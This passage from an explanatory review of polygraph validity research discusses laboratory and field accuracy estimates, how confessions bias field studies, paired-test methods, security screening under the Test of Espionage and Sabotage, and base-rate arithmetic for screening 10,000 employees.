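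Researchers still disagree about which format is better. In *The Polygraph*, a CREST debate with the psychologist Charles Honts, Honts's opponent called the concealed information test "a brilliant test" and repeated the objection that direct accusations also alarm innocent people. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) object in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that few real cases suit the concealed information test. Only Japan uses it widely, with about 5,000 tests a year. Japanese authorities investigated 817,338 crimes in 2018, so even there the test would have played a part in only about 0.6 percent of cases.

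Honts and colleagues add that nobody has a good theory of which details a real offender will remember. Laboratory studies largely avoid this problem because the researchers choose the details and usually test people soon after the staged crime.

### Why the committee expected lower accuracy in practice

Laboratory tests take place under unusually favorable conditions. Participants know whether they committed the act, and they take the test before their memories or feelings fade. The examiners are typically better trained than those in the field, the equipment is in better condition, and everyone follows the same procedure. The stakes are also lower for innocent participants, who may lose a small bonus if they fail but don't risk prosecution as a suspect might.

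Fienberg's committee compared this with the development of medical tests. Researchers first try a new test on people who clearly have a disease and people who clearly do not. They use fresh chemicals, and the technicians work in laboratories that helped develop the test. Doctors then use it on patients who have early or mild disease, have other illnesses, or take drugs that interfere with the result. Tests seldom perform as well in general use as they did in these early trials.

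The committee expected the polygraph's accuracy to fall in the same way. The medical comparison is a good reason to expect some decline, but it cannot show how large, and the committee could not estimate the size. The committee concluded that neither theory nor data justified relying on an A of 0.90 or higher in practice, and many members would have set the limit considerably lower. The median A in studies of real cases was slightly higher, at 0.89, but those studies relied on confessions, which probably inflated their results.

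Polygraph examiners cite Crewson (2003), *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools*, as evidence that the polygraph is about as accurate as many tests in medicine and psychology. The committee agreed that the reported figures were comparable with those for various medical tests. But it pointed out that the value of a medical test also depends on the base rate and on whether doctors have a follow-up test. A polygraph examiner who gets a positive result may not have one.

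### Whether higher stakes make liars easier to detect

Many practitioners argue that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because a real thief has far more to fear than a volunteer who may lose $20. But innocent suspects may be more afraid too, so theory alone does not show whether higher stakes make the test more accurate. The committee therefore looked at the experimental evidence.

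In a 1988 meta-analysis of 14 staged-crime studies, Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin found that the comparison question test was more accurate when participants had stronger incentives. Fienberg's committee discounted this result for several reasons. Studies with stronger incentives also tended to use people other than students and to follow field practice more closely, and many came from Kircher and colleagues' own laboratory, so any of these features might have caused the difference. The incentives were also tiny compared with the stakes in a criminal case. Kircher and colleagues counted a bonus of as little as $5 as strong, and only one study offered an incentive stronger than $20. The committee found no relationship between incentives and accuracy in its own larger sample.

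Ben-Shakhar and Elaad found a similar effect of motivation in concealed information tests. The committee considered their evidence suggestive but could not check it against its own data, because only one of the studies that appeared in both reviews had offered no motivation.

Only one laboratory study in the committee's collection, by Ginton and colleagues, involved consequences outside the experiment that mattered to the participants. It was too small to be useful. Honts and Reavy's summary of laboratory studies lists two guilty and 13 innocent examinees for it.

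In their 2021 meta-analysis, which has more data on this question, Honts and colleagues measured accuracy with a coefficient that is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. It averaged 0.61 in experiments with no explicit incentive, 0.65 in those with some incentive, and 0.76 in real cases. They concluded that experiments somewhat underestimate accuracy in the field. But among the experiments alone, incentives had no statistically significant effect. The evidence that higher stakes increase accuracy therefore comes mainly from the comparison with real cases, where researchers also establish guilt less reliably. If that inflates the field results, it could produce the same pattern even if stakes had no effect.

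Two later experiments on the concealed information test also found no benefit from greater pressure. The editorial *Deception in Court* reports that offering money did not affect a version of the test that measures brain waves. In the other experiment, participants who knew the experimenter was watching them through a camera did not show the expected stronger effect. These pressures were mild, so the results are weak evidence about criminal suspects. Fienberg's committee thought it might be impossible to run a proper experiment with realistic stakes, partly because people assigned to lie would be more likely to drop out.

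### Later estimates

Two later reviews combined the studies statistically, which the committee had declined to do. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the main professional body for examiners, published *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues. Honts and colleagues published the second meta-analysis in 2021. The reviews used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

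| Review | Tests covered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fienberg | Specific incidents, laboratory only | Median A | 0.86 (middle half 0.81 to 0.91) |
| Gougler and colleagues | Single issue, laboratory and field | Proportion of verdicts correct, leaving out inconclusive charts | 0.89 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.95) |
| Gougler and colleagues | Several issues, laboratory and field | Same | 0.85 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.93) |
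| Honts and colleagues | Comparison question tests, laboratory only | Correlation between verdict and truth | 0.64 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.67) |
| Honts and colleagues | Comparison question tests, laboratory and field | Same | 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.79) |

The association carried out its survey because, from 2012, it required members to use validated techniques. A technique needed an average accuracy of at least 90 percent for tests meant as evidence and 80 percent for ordinary investigations. Mike Gougler, a past president, chaired the survey group, which included the president-elect and the editor of the association's journal. The group used 38 studies with 3,723 examinations and required at least two published studies for each technique. It offered to help the developers of techniques that had too few studies. This was a reasonable way to advise members, but it probably selected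 for techniques with favorable results.

The 0.89 figure also leaves out the 11 percent of charts that examiners scored as inconclusive. With those included, about 79 percent of examinees received a correct verdict. Nelson later presented the 0.85 figure as the accuracy of screening tests, but the survey's category also included tests about different aspects of a single known incident.

Gougler and colleagues excluded two techniques with reported accuracy above 99 percent from these averages. The developers of both had taken part in their own studies. For one, the Matte Quadri-Track technique, the data first supplied for two follow-up studies contained only the cases that the scorers had judged correctly. Its developer, Matte, replied that the survey contained "numerous errors and omissions." Gougler and colleagues acknowledged that their averages might be too high because of unpublished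 failures, the involvement of developers and reliance on confessions. In 2020 the association's journal, *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, published an addendum on one more technique.

The 2021 meta-analysis also came from people close to the field. Honts has studied the comparison question test since 1980. Mark Handler, who had worked on the association's survey, was employed by Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology. With Steven Thurber, they analyzed 138 datasets, 59 of which had appeared after the committee finished collecting studies. They calculated the correlation between examinees' true status and their verdicts, treating an inconclusive result as halfway between truthful and deceptive. This method penalizes inconclusive results, while the one behind the association's 0.89 figure does not.

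Honts and colleagues converted their overall correlation of 0.69 into an A of 0.91. The same conversion gives about 0.88 for the experiments alone, which is close to the committee's 0.86. So the newer experiments changed the laboratory estimate very little, and the higher overall figure comes from including real cases. The conversion is rough, because Honts and colleagues considered a combined ROC curve unjustified for studies with such different thresholds.

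They called their estimate conservative because they had included studies that earlier reviewers considered substandard, but poor methods can raise measured accuracy as well as lower it. They looked for signs that researchers had failed to publish unfavorable results and found none. But about 93 percent of the variation among results reflected real differences between studies, not sampling error, and the factors they tested did not appear to explain it. Unexplained variation also led Fienberg's committee not to calculate an average.

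In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, published two years before this meta-analysis, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar objected to claims of 90 percent accuracy. They argued that supporters had misrepresented the committee's findings and that the quality of research had changed little since 2003. They also endorsed an older argument that laboratory participants experience the test as something like a challenging game. Honts and colleagues dismissed most of these objections as unsupported speculation and cited the broadly similar results from laboratories and real cases.

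The critics seem right about the 90 percent figure. On a symmetrical curve, an A of 0.86 means about 78 percent correct verdicts when the two kinds of error are equally common. The dispute over laboratory realism is harder to settle, because agreement between laboratory and field results is reassuring only if the field results are sound. *Lie Detection*, a newer review in a psychology journal, concludes that physiological methods work better than judging people by their nonverbal behavior, but that detection rates remain well below the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

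## Records of real criminal cases

Studies of real cases avoid the main weakness of staged crimes because the examinees are suspects with a great deal to lose. But researchers don't assign who is guilty, so they have to work out afterward who was lying. They usually rely on confessions, which police often obtain by questioning people who have just failed the polygraph, so the test result helps determine which cases researchers can use to evaluate the test.

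### How a field study works

Researchers select tests from the files of a police agency or a polygraph examiner for which they can establish the truth. New scorers who know nothing about the cases then score the charts again, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the truth. Fienberg's committee applied its rule on blind scoring only to these new scorers. The original examiners usually know some of the evidence.

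Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002) describe the process in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* Two of them worked at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, and the third had run the FBI's polygraph unit. They used files from the US Army's criminal investigators, who gave 3,349 polygraph tests in criminal cases between January 1995 and February 1997. The examiners classified 60 percent of the tests as deceptive, 26 percent as truthful and 14 percent as inconclusive. A total of 1,146 examinees confessed.

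To establish guilt or innocence, Krapohl and colleagues accepted confessions that had not been withdrawn, forensic evidence such as surveillance tapes, and evidence that no crime had occurred. They did not accept eyewitness testimony or court verdicts, and they limited the study to a single test format. The resulting sample included 177 guilty people who had confessed and 61 who had not confessed but whose guilt other evidence established.

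Only 16 innocent people met the study's standards. In five of these cases, missing property turned out not to have been stolen, and in the other 11, someone else confessed. A computer program then measured the charts and applied fixed thresholds. With so few innocent people, the study could reveal little about false positives.

### The seven studies that qualified

Only seven field studies met the criteria set by Fienberg's committee. They covered 582 tests, with 25 to 122 per study. The committee calculated values of A from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. With so few studies, that median was statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory median of 0.86.

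The highest value came from a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company, who had developed the test format and scoring system it evaluated. According to Fienberg's committee, the dissertation covered 122 tests, of which seven were inconclusive and none were wrong. Leaving it out would not change the overall result much, because the two studies the committee rated best had values of 0.91 and 0.89.

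A more serious problem was that all seven studies took cases with known outcomes from old records, and none established the truth independently of the polygraph examination. The committee wrote that this "must inflate apparent accuracy, perhaps to a significant degree."

### How confessions inflate accuracy

Fienberg's committee illustrated the problem with an imaginary city in which 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph test and 200 of them fail. Police and suspects both believe the test works, so a guilty suspect who fails is three times as likely to confess as one who passes.

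| Guilty suspects | Number tested | Share who confess | Number who confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Passed the test | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 300 | | 70 |

If nobody resolves the other 230 cases, a researcher who studies confirmed cases will see only the 70 people who confessed. Of these, 60 failed the test, so its sensitivity appears to be 60/70, or 86 percent. The true figure is 200/300, or 67 percent. If the true sensitivity were 80 percent, the same confession rates would produce 78 confessions, and the apparent figure would be 92 percent.

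The general formula is:

measured sensitivity = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the true sensitivity, and *k* is how many times more likely guilty people are to confess if they fail than if they pass. There is no bias when *k* is 1, but when *k* is 10, a true sensitivity of 67 percent appears to be 95 percent. The number of confessions does not affect the expected result, so collecting more cases of the same kind would not reduce the bias.

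The effect on A can also be large. If the test in the imaginary city flags 20 percent of innocent suspects and the scores follow bell curves, the true sensitivity of 67 percent corresponds to an A of about 0.82, while the measured 86 percent corresponds to about 0.91.

A similar bias can hide false positives. Innocent suspects often enter a study because someone else confessed. If an innocent person fails the test, investigators may concentrate on that person and never find the real offender, so the mistake never enters the data. Using physical evidence instead of confessions does not entirely solve the problem, because a failed test may lead police to search harder for evidence. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors investigate patients with positive results more thoroughly than those with negative results.

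### What the examiner already knows

An examiner who knows the evidence against a suspect can let it influence the verdict. Blind scoring removes that influence, but not any effect that the examiner's expectations had on the suspect's reactions during the test.

A 1991 study of police cases in Vancouver by Christopher Patrick and William Iacono suggests that information from outside the polygraph chart can greatly affect examiners' accuracy. As Krapohl and colleagues describe it, Patrick and Iacono began with 402 possible cases and found 89 in which they considered the truth certain. Blind scorers correctly judged 98 percent of the 52 guilty suspects but did little better than chance with the 37 innocent ones. The original examiners were far more accurate with the innocent suspects, possibly because they knew about the cases and could watch the suspects' behavior.

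The poor results with innocent people may have other explanations. Krapohl and colleagues suggested that the police might have chosen a threshold that let very few guilty people pass. Charles Honts partly repeated the study in 1996 and found better results for innocent suspects. He questioned how Patrick and Iacono had defined innocence. In one case, an examiner asked, "Did you steal the diamond ring?" The suspect failed, and then said that his brother had stolen the ring and that he had only sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted this as a false positive, but Honts argued that the suspect had intended to deceive the examiner about the theft. Researchers may disagree about whether a verdict was correct even when they have a full account of what happened.

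### Did the review support 90 percent accuracy?

The field median of 0.89 corresponds to about 81 percent correct verdicts when the two kinds of error are equally common. It therefore does not support the claim of 90 percent accuracy that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar rejected in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They also pointed out that the committee had considered the test's error rate unknown.

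To show how far confessions could distort a field study, they used a version of a thought experiment that Iacono had published in 1991. In the original, there are 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph that is no better than a coin toss. The examiner tests the guilty suspect first in half of the cases and does not test the second suspect if the first one fails. One-fifth of the guilty suspects who fail confess, and nobody else does. The results can be worked out as follows:

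- **Guilty suspect first (400 crimes).** Half of the guilty suspects fail, and 40 of those 200 confess. The examiner never tests the innocent suspects in those 40 cases.
- **Innocent suspect first (400 crimes).** Half of the innocent suspects pass, so the examiner goes on to test 200 guilty suspects. Of these, 100 fail and 20 confess. Their confessions also clear the 20 innocent suspects who had already passed.

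A researcher who collects the confirmed cases will have 60 guilty people who all failed and 20 innocent people who all passed. If the new scorers read the charts the same way the original examiner did, a coin toss will appear to be 100 percent accurate.

Honts and Steven Thurber (2019) replied in the polygraph association's journal, *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, that the assumptions are unrealistic. They knew of no study in which a comparison question test had performed at chance. Many cases do not have exactly two suspects, and police usually test the others if the first one fails without confessing. Guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, when new evidence appears or as part of a plea bargain, and innocent people sometimes confess too.

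Several of these objections are reasonable, and the thought experiment is an extreme case. But Honts and Thurber did not address the committee's own example, which rests on much weaker assumptions. In that example, the polygraph works fairly well, some guilty people confess after passing, and the number of suspects per crime is irrelevant. The bias arises whenever failing makes a guilty person more likely to confess and unresolved cases drop out of the study. False confessions could increase the bias, because the study may count an innocent person who fails and then confesses as a liar whom the test caught.

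Honts and Thurber also overstated the view they were refuting. They attributed to Iacono the hypothesis that the polygraph is no better than chance and that all confession-based studies greatly exaggerate its accuracy. Evidence that the polygraph beats chance is not evidence against the claim that these studies exaggerate. The committee believed both that the polygraph beats chance and that field studies overstate its accuracy.

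### Evidence on the size of the bias

Honts and Thurber argued that confessions do not distort the results much, partly because laboratory and field studies show similar accuracy. But the 2021 meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues found higher accuracy in field studies. Either confession bias or higher stakes could explain the difference.

They also cited a review of 215 exonerations in cases that involved polygraph tests. In 44 of these cases the innocent person had passed a test before trial, and in 23 they had failed. This is better than a coin toss, but it implies that about a third of the people with a recorded pass or fail were false positives. People who win exoneration are also an unusual group. For example, a passed test might help persuade lawyers to take up a prisoner's case, while a failed one might help cause the wrongful conviction.

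The most relevant evidence compares guilty people who confessed with those caught by other means. In a 1996 study, Honts found no relationship between a test's accuracy and the strength of the evidence confirming the case. In a larger Army study, Krapohl and colleagues also found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. Their reported statistics imply that the computer program classed 135 of the 177 confessors (76 percent) and 47 of the 61 others (77 percent) as deceptive, counting inconclusive charts as misses.

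This is evidence against a large bias in that agency. In the committee's imaginary city, the test caught 86 percent of the suspects who confessed but only 61 percent (140 of 230) of those who did not. The Army study would probably have detected a gap that large, though it could easily have missed one of 10 percentage points.

The comparison is fair only if the 61 people who did not confess are typical of guilty people who do not confess. If failed tests helped lead investigators to the evidence against these 61, guilty people who passed would be missing from both groups. Krapohl and colleagues thought this less likely in the Army, where investigators gathered evidence and used the polygraph at the same time. Army investigators also questioned suspects several days before the test and usually did not test anyone who confessed at that stage, so the confessors in the study may differ from those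 elsewhere. Krapohl and colleagues limited their conclusion to agencies with similar practices.

Older studies are less informative. In research on Secret Service cases, people who confessed had scores about 20 percent further toward deception than people in unconfirmed cases. But examiners had judged the people in those unconfirmed cases deceptive, so the comparison left out guilty people who had passed the test.

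The committee's reasoning about confession bias still holds, but there is little evidence that the effect is always as large as in its example. The field studies cannot settle the question because nearly all of them use the same method. Even Honts and colleagues, who defend the polygraph's accuracy, called the methods of the 50 field datasets they reviewed "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant."

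### Estimating accuracy without knowing who lied

In 2019, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar discussed a new method that Avital Ginton had published in 2013. It uses disputes in which two people give opposing accounts and both take a polygraph test. One of them must be lying, but the researcher does not need to know which.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the test is correct with probability *p* for liars and truthful people alike, and examiners may not call a result inconclusive. One person will pass and the other will fail if both verdicts are correct or both are wrong. The expected share of pairs with opposite verdicts is therefore:

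*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If 68 percent of the pairs have opposite verdicts, *p* is either 0.8 or 0.2, because both values give 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Choosing 0.8 requires assuming that the test is better than chance.

Ginton estimated that the test correctly identified 94 percent of liars and 83.5 percent of truthful people, after excluding the 20 percent of cases that were inconclusive. When every case had to receive a verdict, accuracy fell to 80 percent for both groups. On a symmetrical ROC curve, that corresponds to an A of about 0.88, almost the same as the committee's median for field studies. This result is some evidence that confessions had not greatly inflated the earlier figures, but it does not support a claim of 90 percent accuracy for all examinees.

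The method avoids the problem of confessions but relies on other assumptions. It assumes that exactly one person in each pair is lying, which may not be true if both have distorted the story or one is sincerely mistaken. It also assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If an examiner knows that the first person failed and therefore expects the second to pass, there will be too many opposite verdicts. An examiner who tossed a coin for the first person and gave the second the opposite verdict would produce opposite verdicts in every pair, and the formula would show perfect accuracy.

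Iacono and Ben-Shakhar praised the idea behind Ginton's technique but rejected his results. In *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), Ginton accused them of relying on speculation and misunderstanding the data. Ben‐Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021) that his estimates "cannot be trusted." According to Honts and colleagues, a Chinese study that also used paired tests found accuracy close to the average for field studies. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot confirm the assumptions that the Chinese study shares with Ginton's.

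### The field experiment that nobody had done

Fienberg's committee found no experiment on polygraph validity in a real testing program. The most rigorous design it described would apply the placebo comparison to real examinees, randomly assigning them to a genuine test or to one that displayed the responses of someone else, perhaps in an adjacent room. As far as possible, examinees, examiners and scorers would not know which test was being used. Researchers would later establish the truth in the same way for everyone, without using the test results. The agency might file those results away without acting on them.

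The committee also suggested training actors to lie or tell the truth and sending them to examiners as if they were applicants for sensitive jobs. Researchers would then know the truth in advance, as they do in a laboratory, while the examiners would be doing their normal work. The actors would still have less to fear than real applicants.

The psychologist David Lykken had proposed something similar for criminal cases. FBI examiners would test suspects as usual, but nobody would act on the results or interrogate the people who failed. A panel would later try to determine the truth from all the other evidence. Krapohl and colleagues considered this impractical because the FBI was unlikely to give up an investigative tool in serious cases.

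The committee recognized that agencies that trust the polygraph might consider it unethical to withhold results, and that errors during an experiment could lead to lawsuits. It pointed out that medical researchers had faced similar obstacles and found ways to overcome or reduce most of them. It also suggested a compromise in which the examiner would see false tracings for some of the measurements while the machine stored the real ones for investigators to use afterward.

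A much simpler proposal was for examiners to keep a detailed log of routine tests, recording exactly when the examinee admitted anything and whether the examiner had just said that the chart showed deception. Researchers could then separate confessions that a failed test helped produce from other confessions. The field studies the committee reviewed generally did not report this information.

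## Screening employees when no particular act is suspected

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests about a theft or some other known event, but the Department of Energy wanted to test scientists whom nobody suspected of anything. Fienberg's committee thought that studies of specific incidents had little direct relevance to this kind of screening, for three reasons.

Because screening doesn't investigate a particular act, its relevant questions have to be general. In a comparison question test, the baseline questions also ask vaguely about past misconduct, so the two kinds of question become more alike. People's reactions to them may then differ less, whether or not they are lying.

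Examinees may also not know what counts as a "yes," as in the earlier example of the badly wrapped report. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that examinees may believe they are lying when their answer is true, or telling the truth when it is false.

The third is that very few examinees are guilty. In studies of specific incidents, often about half of the examinees are guilty, and the share is almost always above 20 percent. Among weapons scientists, almost certainly far fewer than 1 percent are spies. This low rate may change how examiners behave, as discussed earlier, and it greatly changes what a failed test means.

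### The 85 employees who reacted

In the Energy Department's screening test, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage (TES), examiners ask about espionage, sabotage, giving classified information to unauthorized people and unauthorized contact with foreigners. The department had written guidelines on which acts the questions covered, and Fienberg's committee thought these probably resolved many of the examinees' doubts. But the committee also found that the department's staff did not agree on what the test was meant to detect. A 2016 government manual, the *NCCA Test for Espionage and Sabotage Administration Guide*, contains similar guidance for examiners in an appendix on the topics that each relevant question covers.

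Among the first 2,000 people in the department's program, 85 showed a "significant response" and needed more charts or another test. All 85 then admitted minor infractions, and the department cleared them. The committee's examples of minor infractions included briefly leaving a secure computer on and what examiners call "pillow talk." According to Fienberg, whether these 85 results were correct depends on the target of the test:

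| Examinee | If the target is serious breaches | If the target is any infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted, then admitted something minor | False positive | True positive |
| Did not react, but had done something minor | True negative | False negative |

Agency officials repeatedly told the committee that they wanted to find serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 results were false positives, unless someone was still hiding a serious breach. But the examiners seemed to count a case of pillow talk as a success for the test, and some representatives of the program considered the test highly accurate because all 85 people had eventually admitted something.

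The examiners also seemed to count a pass as correct even when the person had committed similar infractions. They were using the broad target for people who reacted and the narrow one for people who did not, so the test could hardly ever be wrong.

Many people told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. If all 2,000 examinees had done so, a test for infractions would have caught only about 4 percent of them. The department could have investigated this by giving some of the people who passed the same questioning as those who failed. If both groups had confessed to infractions equally often, the 85 admissions would not have been evidence that the charts were accurate.

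### Experiments that imitated screening

The committee examined seven screening studies, four of which met its minimum standards. In most of them, some volunteers carried out a staged act, and examiners then asked everyone fairly general questions.

Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and Steven Barger reported three such experiments in 1989. In the first, the examiners failed to identify 66 percent of the guilty participants as deceptive. They used different questions and methods, so it is hard to know why. Examiners did better at identifying guilty people in the second experiment, which compared one test about several crimes with a series of separate tests. The third retested some of the people from the first, so its results are hard to interpret.

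The Defense Department's polygraph institute produced more favorable results for the TES. The institute began developing the test around 1992, and all Defense Department agencies had adopted it for security screening by fiscal year 1994, according to *Can we trust counterintelligence polygraph tests?* The TES is more standardized than the older screening format and uses directed-lie comparison questions. It also covers fewer issues, as the institute's staff explained in *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates*.

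*A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995) describes the institute's first large experiment. Examiners using the TES correctly classified 81 percent of the guilty participants, compared with 52 and 43 percent for two versions of the older format. The report is dated June 1995, after the agencies had switched, although they may have seen the results earlier. In the second experiment, examiners correctly classified 83 percent of the guilty participants and 98 percent of the innocent ones.

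Only one study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES), by Reed, met the committee's standards. Its results corresponded to an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent. This is better than the median A of 0.86 for laboratory studies of specific incidents.

However, Fienberg's committee found a bias that affected all three TES studies. The researchers had told guilty participants to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when someone didn't confess, the examiner knew immediately that the result was a false positive. The examiner then questioned the person further, partly to look for an innocent explanation of the reaction, and the researchers removed some people who had one. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the guilty people the test had caught.

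In the second experiment, the researchers excluded two innocent participants because they had "real world" explanations for their reactions. The 98 percent accuracy among the roughly 50 remaining innocent participants implies one error. Counting the two excluded people would have raised the total to three.

The effect on A can be smaller. Suppose a study reports 22 false positives among 100 innocent participants, but the researchers had removed 10 others. The real rate would be 32 out of 110, or 29 percent. If sensitivity stayed at 85 percent, A would fall from 0.90 to about 0.87.

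In the experiments, the examiners already knew that anyone who did not confess was innocent. Examiners in the field also clear people who have a good explanation, but without that knowledge they might clear a real spy who offers one. This difference weakens the argument that the exclusions are justified because they match field practice.

The other two studies that met the committee's standards, by Raskin and Kircher (1990) and Honts and Amato (1999), were small pilot studies of pre-employment tests. Their accuracy was in the bottom quarter of all the results the committee collected.

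All these experiments were probably easier than real screening. The guilty participants knew exactly what they had done and that they were supposed to lie about it. Real employees may have several minor infractions in mind and may not be sure which ones the examiner wants to hear about. The committee expected this uncertainty to add random variation to their reactions and so reduce accuracy.

### Finding the question that someone lied about

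An examiner who believes an employee is lying needs to know which answer was false. *The Detection of Deception for Multiple Issues* (Barland, Honts and Barger, 1990) describes in detail what appears to be the second of the three 1989 experiments, which produced a striking result on whether examiners could identify the false answer.

The participants were 100 trainees at Fort McClellan, an Army base in Alabama. The researchers randomly assigned each to commit none, one, two or all three of these acts: stealing a "classified" document, photographing classified equipment and smashing classified equipment. Thirteen instructors from the polygraph institute then tested them. Half the trainees took one test covering all three acts, and the other half took three separate tests. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

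The examiners could often tell that a person was lying about something. They classed 57 of the 77 guilty trainees as deceptive on at least one crime and only 5 as truthful on all of them. They also classed 3 of the 23 innocent trainees as deceptive. But once someone had committed at least one of the crimes, the examiners could not tell which:

| Verdict on one particular crime | Guilty trainees who had committed it | Guilty trainees who had committed only other crimes |
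|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 36% | 36% |
| Inconclusive | 35% | 38% |
| Truthful | 29% | 26% |

A trainee who had stolen the document but not smashed the equipment was about as likely to fail the questions about smashing it as one who had. Excluding inconclusive results, the examiners missed 45 percent of the crimes that guilty trainees had committed.

Other studies had inconsistent results. The first two TES studies also failed to identify the false answers reliably, while two studies from 1998 succeeded. An earlier study, *Validation and Screening Study of CI Screening Test* (Barland, 1981), compared several ways of evaluating its results and found that only one could identify the exact question people had lied about.

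An examiner who pursues only the question that drew the strongest reaction may miss the more serious offense. Suppose an employee has passed secrets to a foreign government but reacts most strongly to a question about unauthorized contacts. The examiner asks about contacts, the employee admits to an unreported dinner, and the examiner considers the matter closed. Barland and colleagues warned against the common practice of retesting people only on the questions that produced a reaction, and recommended interrogating them on every issue. Fienberg's committee, which had heard conflicting accounts from agencies about how closely examiners concentrated on particular questions, gave similar advice.

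The finding is also a problem for the theory of the test. Polygraph examiners assume that people react more strongly to a question when they answer it with a lie. If a lie about one subject also produces reactions to truthful answers about others, the chart may indicate that a person is worried, but the test does not work the way examiners think it does.

### The Atlanta airport study

The committee found only one study of real screening. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998) examined 769 relevant-irrelevant tests of people who applied for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The applicants answered four relevant questions, which covered convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana use in the previous 30 days. The researchers checked the answers against public records and urine tests, though in an unknown number of cases they relied on confessions.

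The results correspond to an A of 0.81, which is well above chance but in the bottom quarter of the studies the committee used. The committee left the study out of its main analysis because the examiners had scored the charts by general impression, so nobody else could repeat the scoring.

Even this study provides little evidence about how well the polygraph would find spies. "Have you been convicted of a felony in the state of Georgia?" is a much clearer question than whether someone has ever committed a security violation. More than three-quarters of the applicants gave at least one false answer, whereas almost no weapons scientists are spies. The committee guessed that the polygraph would be less accurate in other kinds of security screening.

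There is little direct evidence for that guess. In its chapter on accuracy, Fienberg's committee wrote that the polygraph was generally less accurate in the screening studies than in studies of specific incidents, but conceded that the limited evidence did not strongly support this. In the executive summary, it placed accuracy in the four simulations in the same range as in other laboratory studies. The case for lower accuracy therefore depends mainly on the ambiguity of real screening. The later estimate of 0.85 for screening tests is inconclusive because it included some tests about single incidents.

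Evidence on pre-employment screening is even weaker, because the committee found no study of whether polygraph results predict an applicant's later conduct. An agency could test this by comparing the scores of the people it hired with their later conduct, but it would learn nothing about the people it turned away.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee's argument against screening does not depend on these few studies. The committee generously assumed that the polygraph had an A of 0.90 in screening, then calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies.

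| Result | Spies, threshold that catches 80% | Other employees, same threshold | Spies, threshold that catches 20% | Other employees, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

With the lower threshold, 1,606 people fail, and the agency still has to work out which eight are spies. With the higher one, it has only 41 people to investigate, but eight spies pass and keep their access to secrets. At an intermediate threshold, five spies and 340 innocent people fail.

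Issues in Science and Technology calls this a "beyond-the-best-case" analysis because neither theory nor research suggests that polygraph tests can consistently be this accurate in the field.

### How to derive the table

The committee used a simple model, which it describes in an appendix. Scores for innocent people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for spies follow the same curve shifted toward deception by a distance *d*. The accuracy index *A*, which is the area under the ROC curve, determines *d* and therefore the share of innocent people the test would flag for any given share of spies it catches.

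The difference between the scores of a randomly chosen spy and a randomly chosen innocent person also follows a bell curve, with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. A is the chance that this difference is positive:

A = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Turning the formula around gives *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A), where Φ⁻¹ is the point below which a given share of the curve lies. The false positives then take four steps to calculate:

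1. For an A of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282, so *d* is 1.414 × 1.282, or about 1.812.
2. To catch 80 percent of spies, the threshold has to be 0.842 below the center of their curve. That puts it 1.812 − 0.842, or about 0.971, above the center of the innocent curve.
3. The share of innocent people who score above that threshold is 1 − Φ(0.971), or about 16.58 percent.
4. Multiplying this by 9,990 innocent employees gives about 1,657 false positives.

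This is slightly more than the 1,598 in the committee's table, which is 16 percent of 9,990. The difference seems to come from someone dropping all digits after the first two significant ones in the false positive rates. For the higher threshold, the same method gives a rate of 0.398 percent, while the table's 39 people correspond to 0.39 percent. For the intermediate threshold, the rate is 3.50 percent in the model and 3.4 percent in the table.

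The committee's own notes support this explanation. For the same case, they give at least 208 false positives for each spy caught, or 1,664 for eight spies, which is within half a percent of the formula's result. The committee warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, because real scores may not follow two equal bell curves, but it expected any other plausible model to give results of the same order of magnitude.

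### Why the base rate matters so much

The false positive index, or innocent people flagged per guilty person caught, depends on three quantities. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

false positive index = (*f*/*s*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

The first part depends on the test and its threshold. The second part is the ratio of innocent to guilty people among those tested, so it depends only on who takes the test. It is 1 when half of them are guilty and 999 when one in 1,000 is.

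Consider a test with an A of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty. It flags about 11.7 percent of innocent people. If 10,000 people take it, the results are very different for criminal suspects and for employees:

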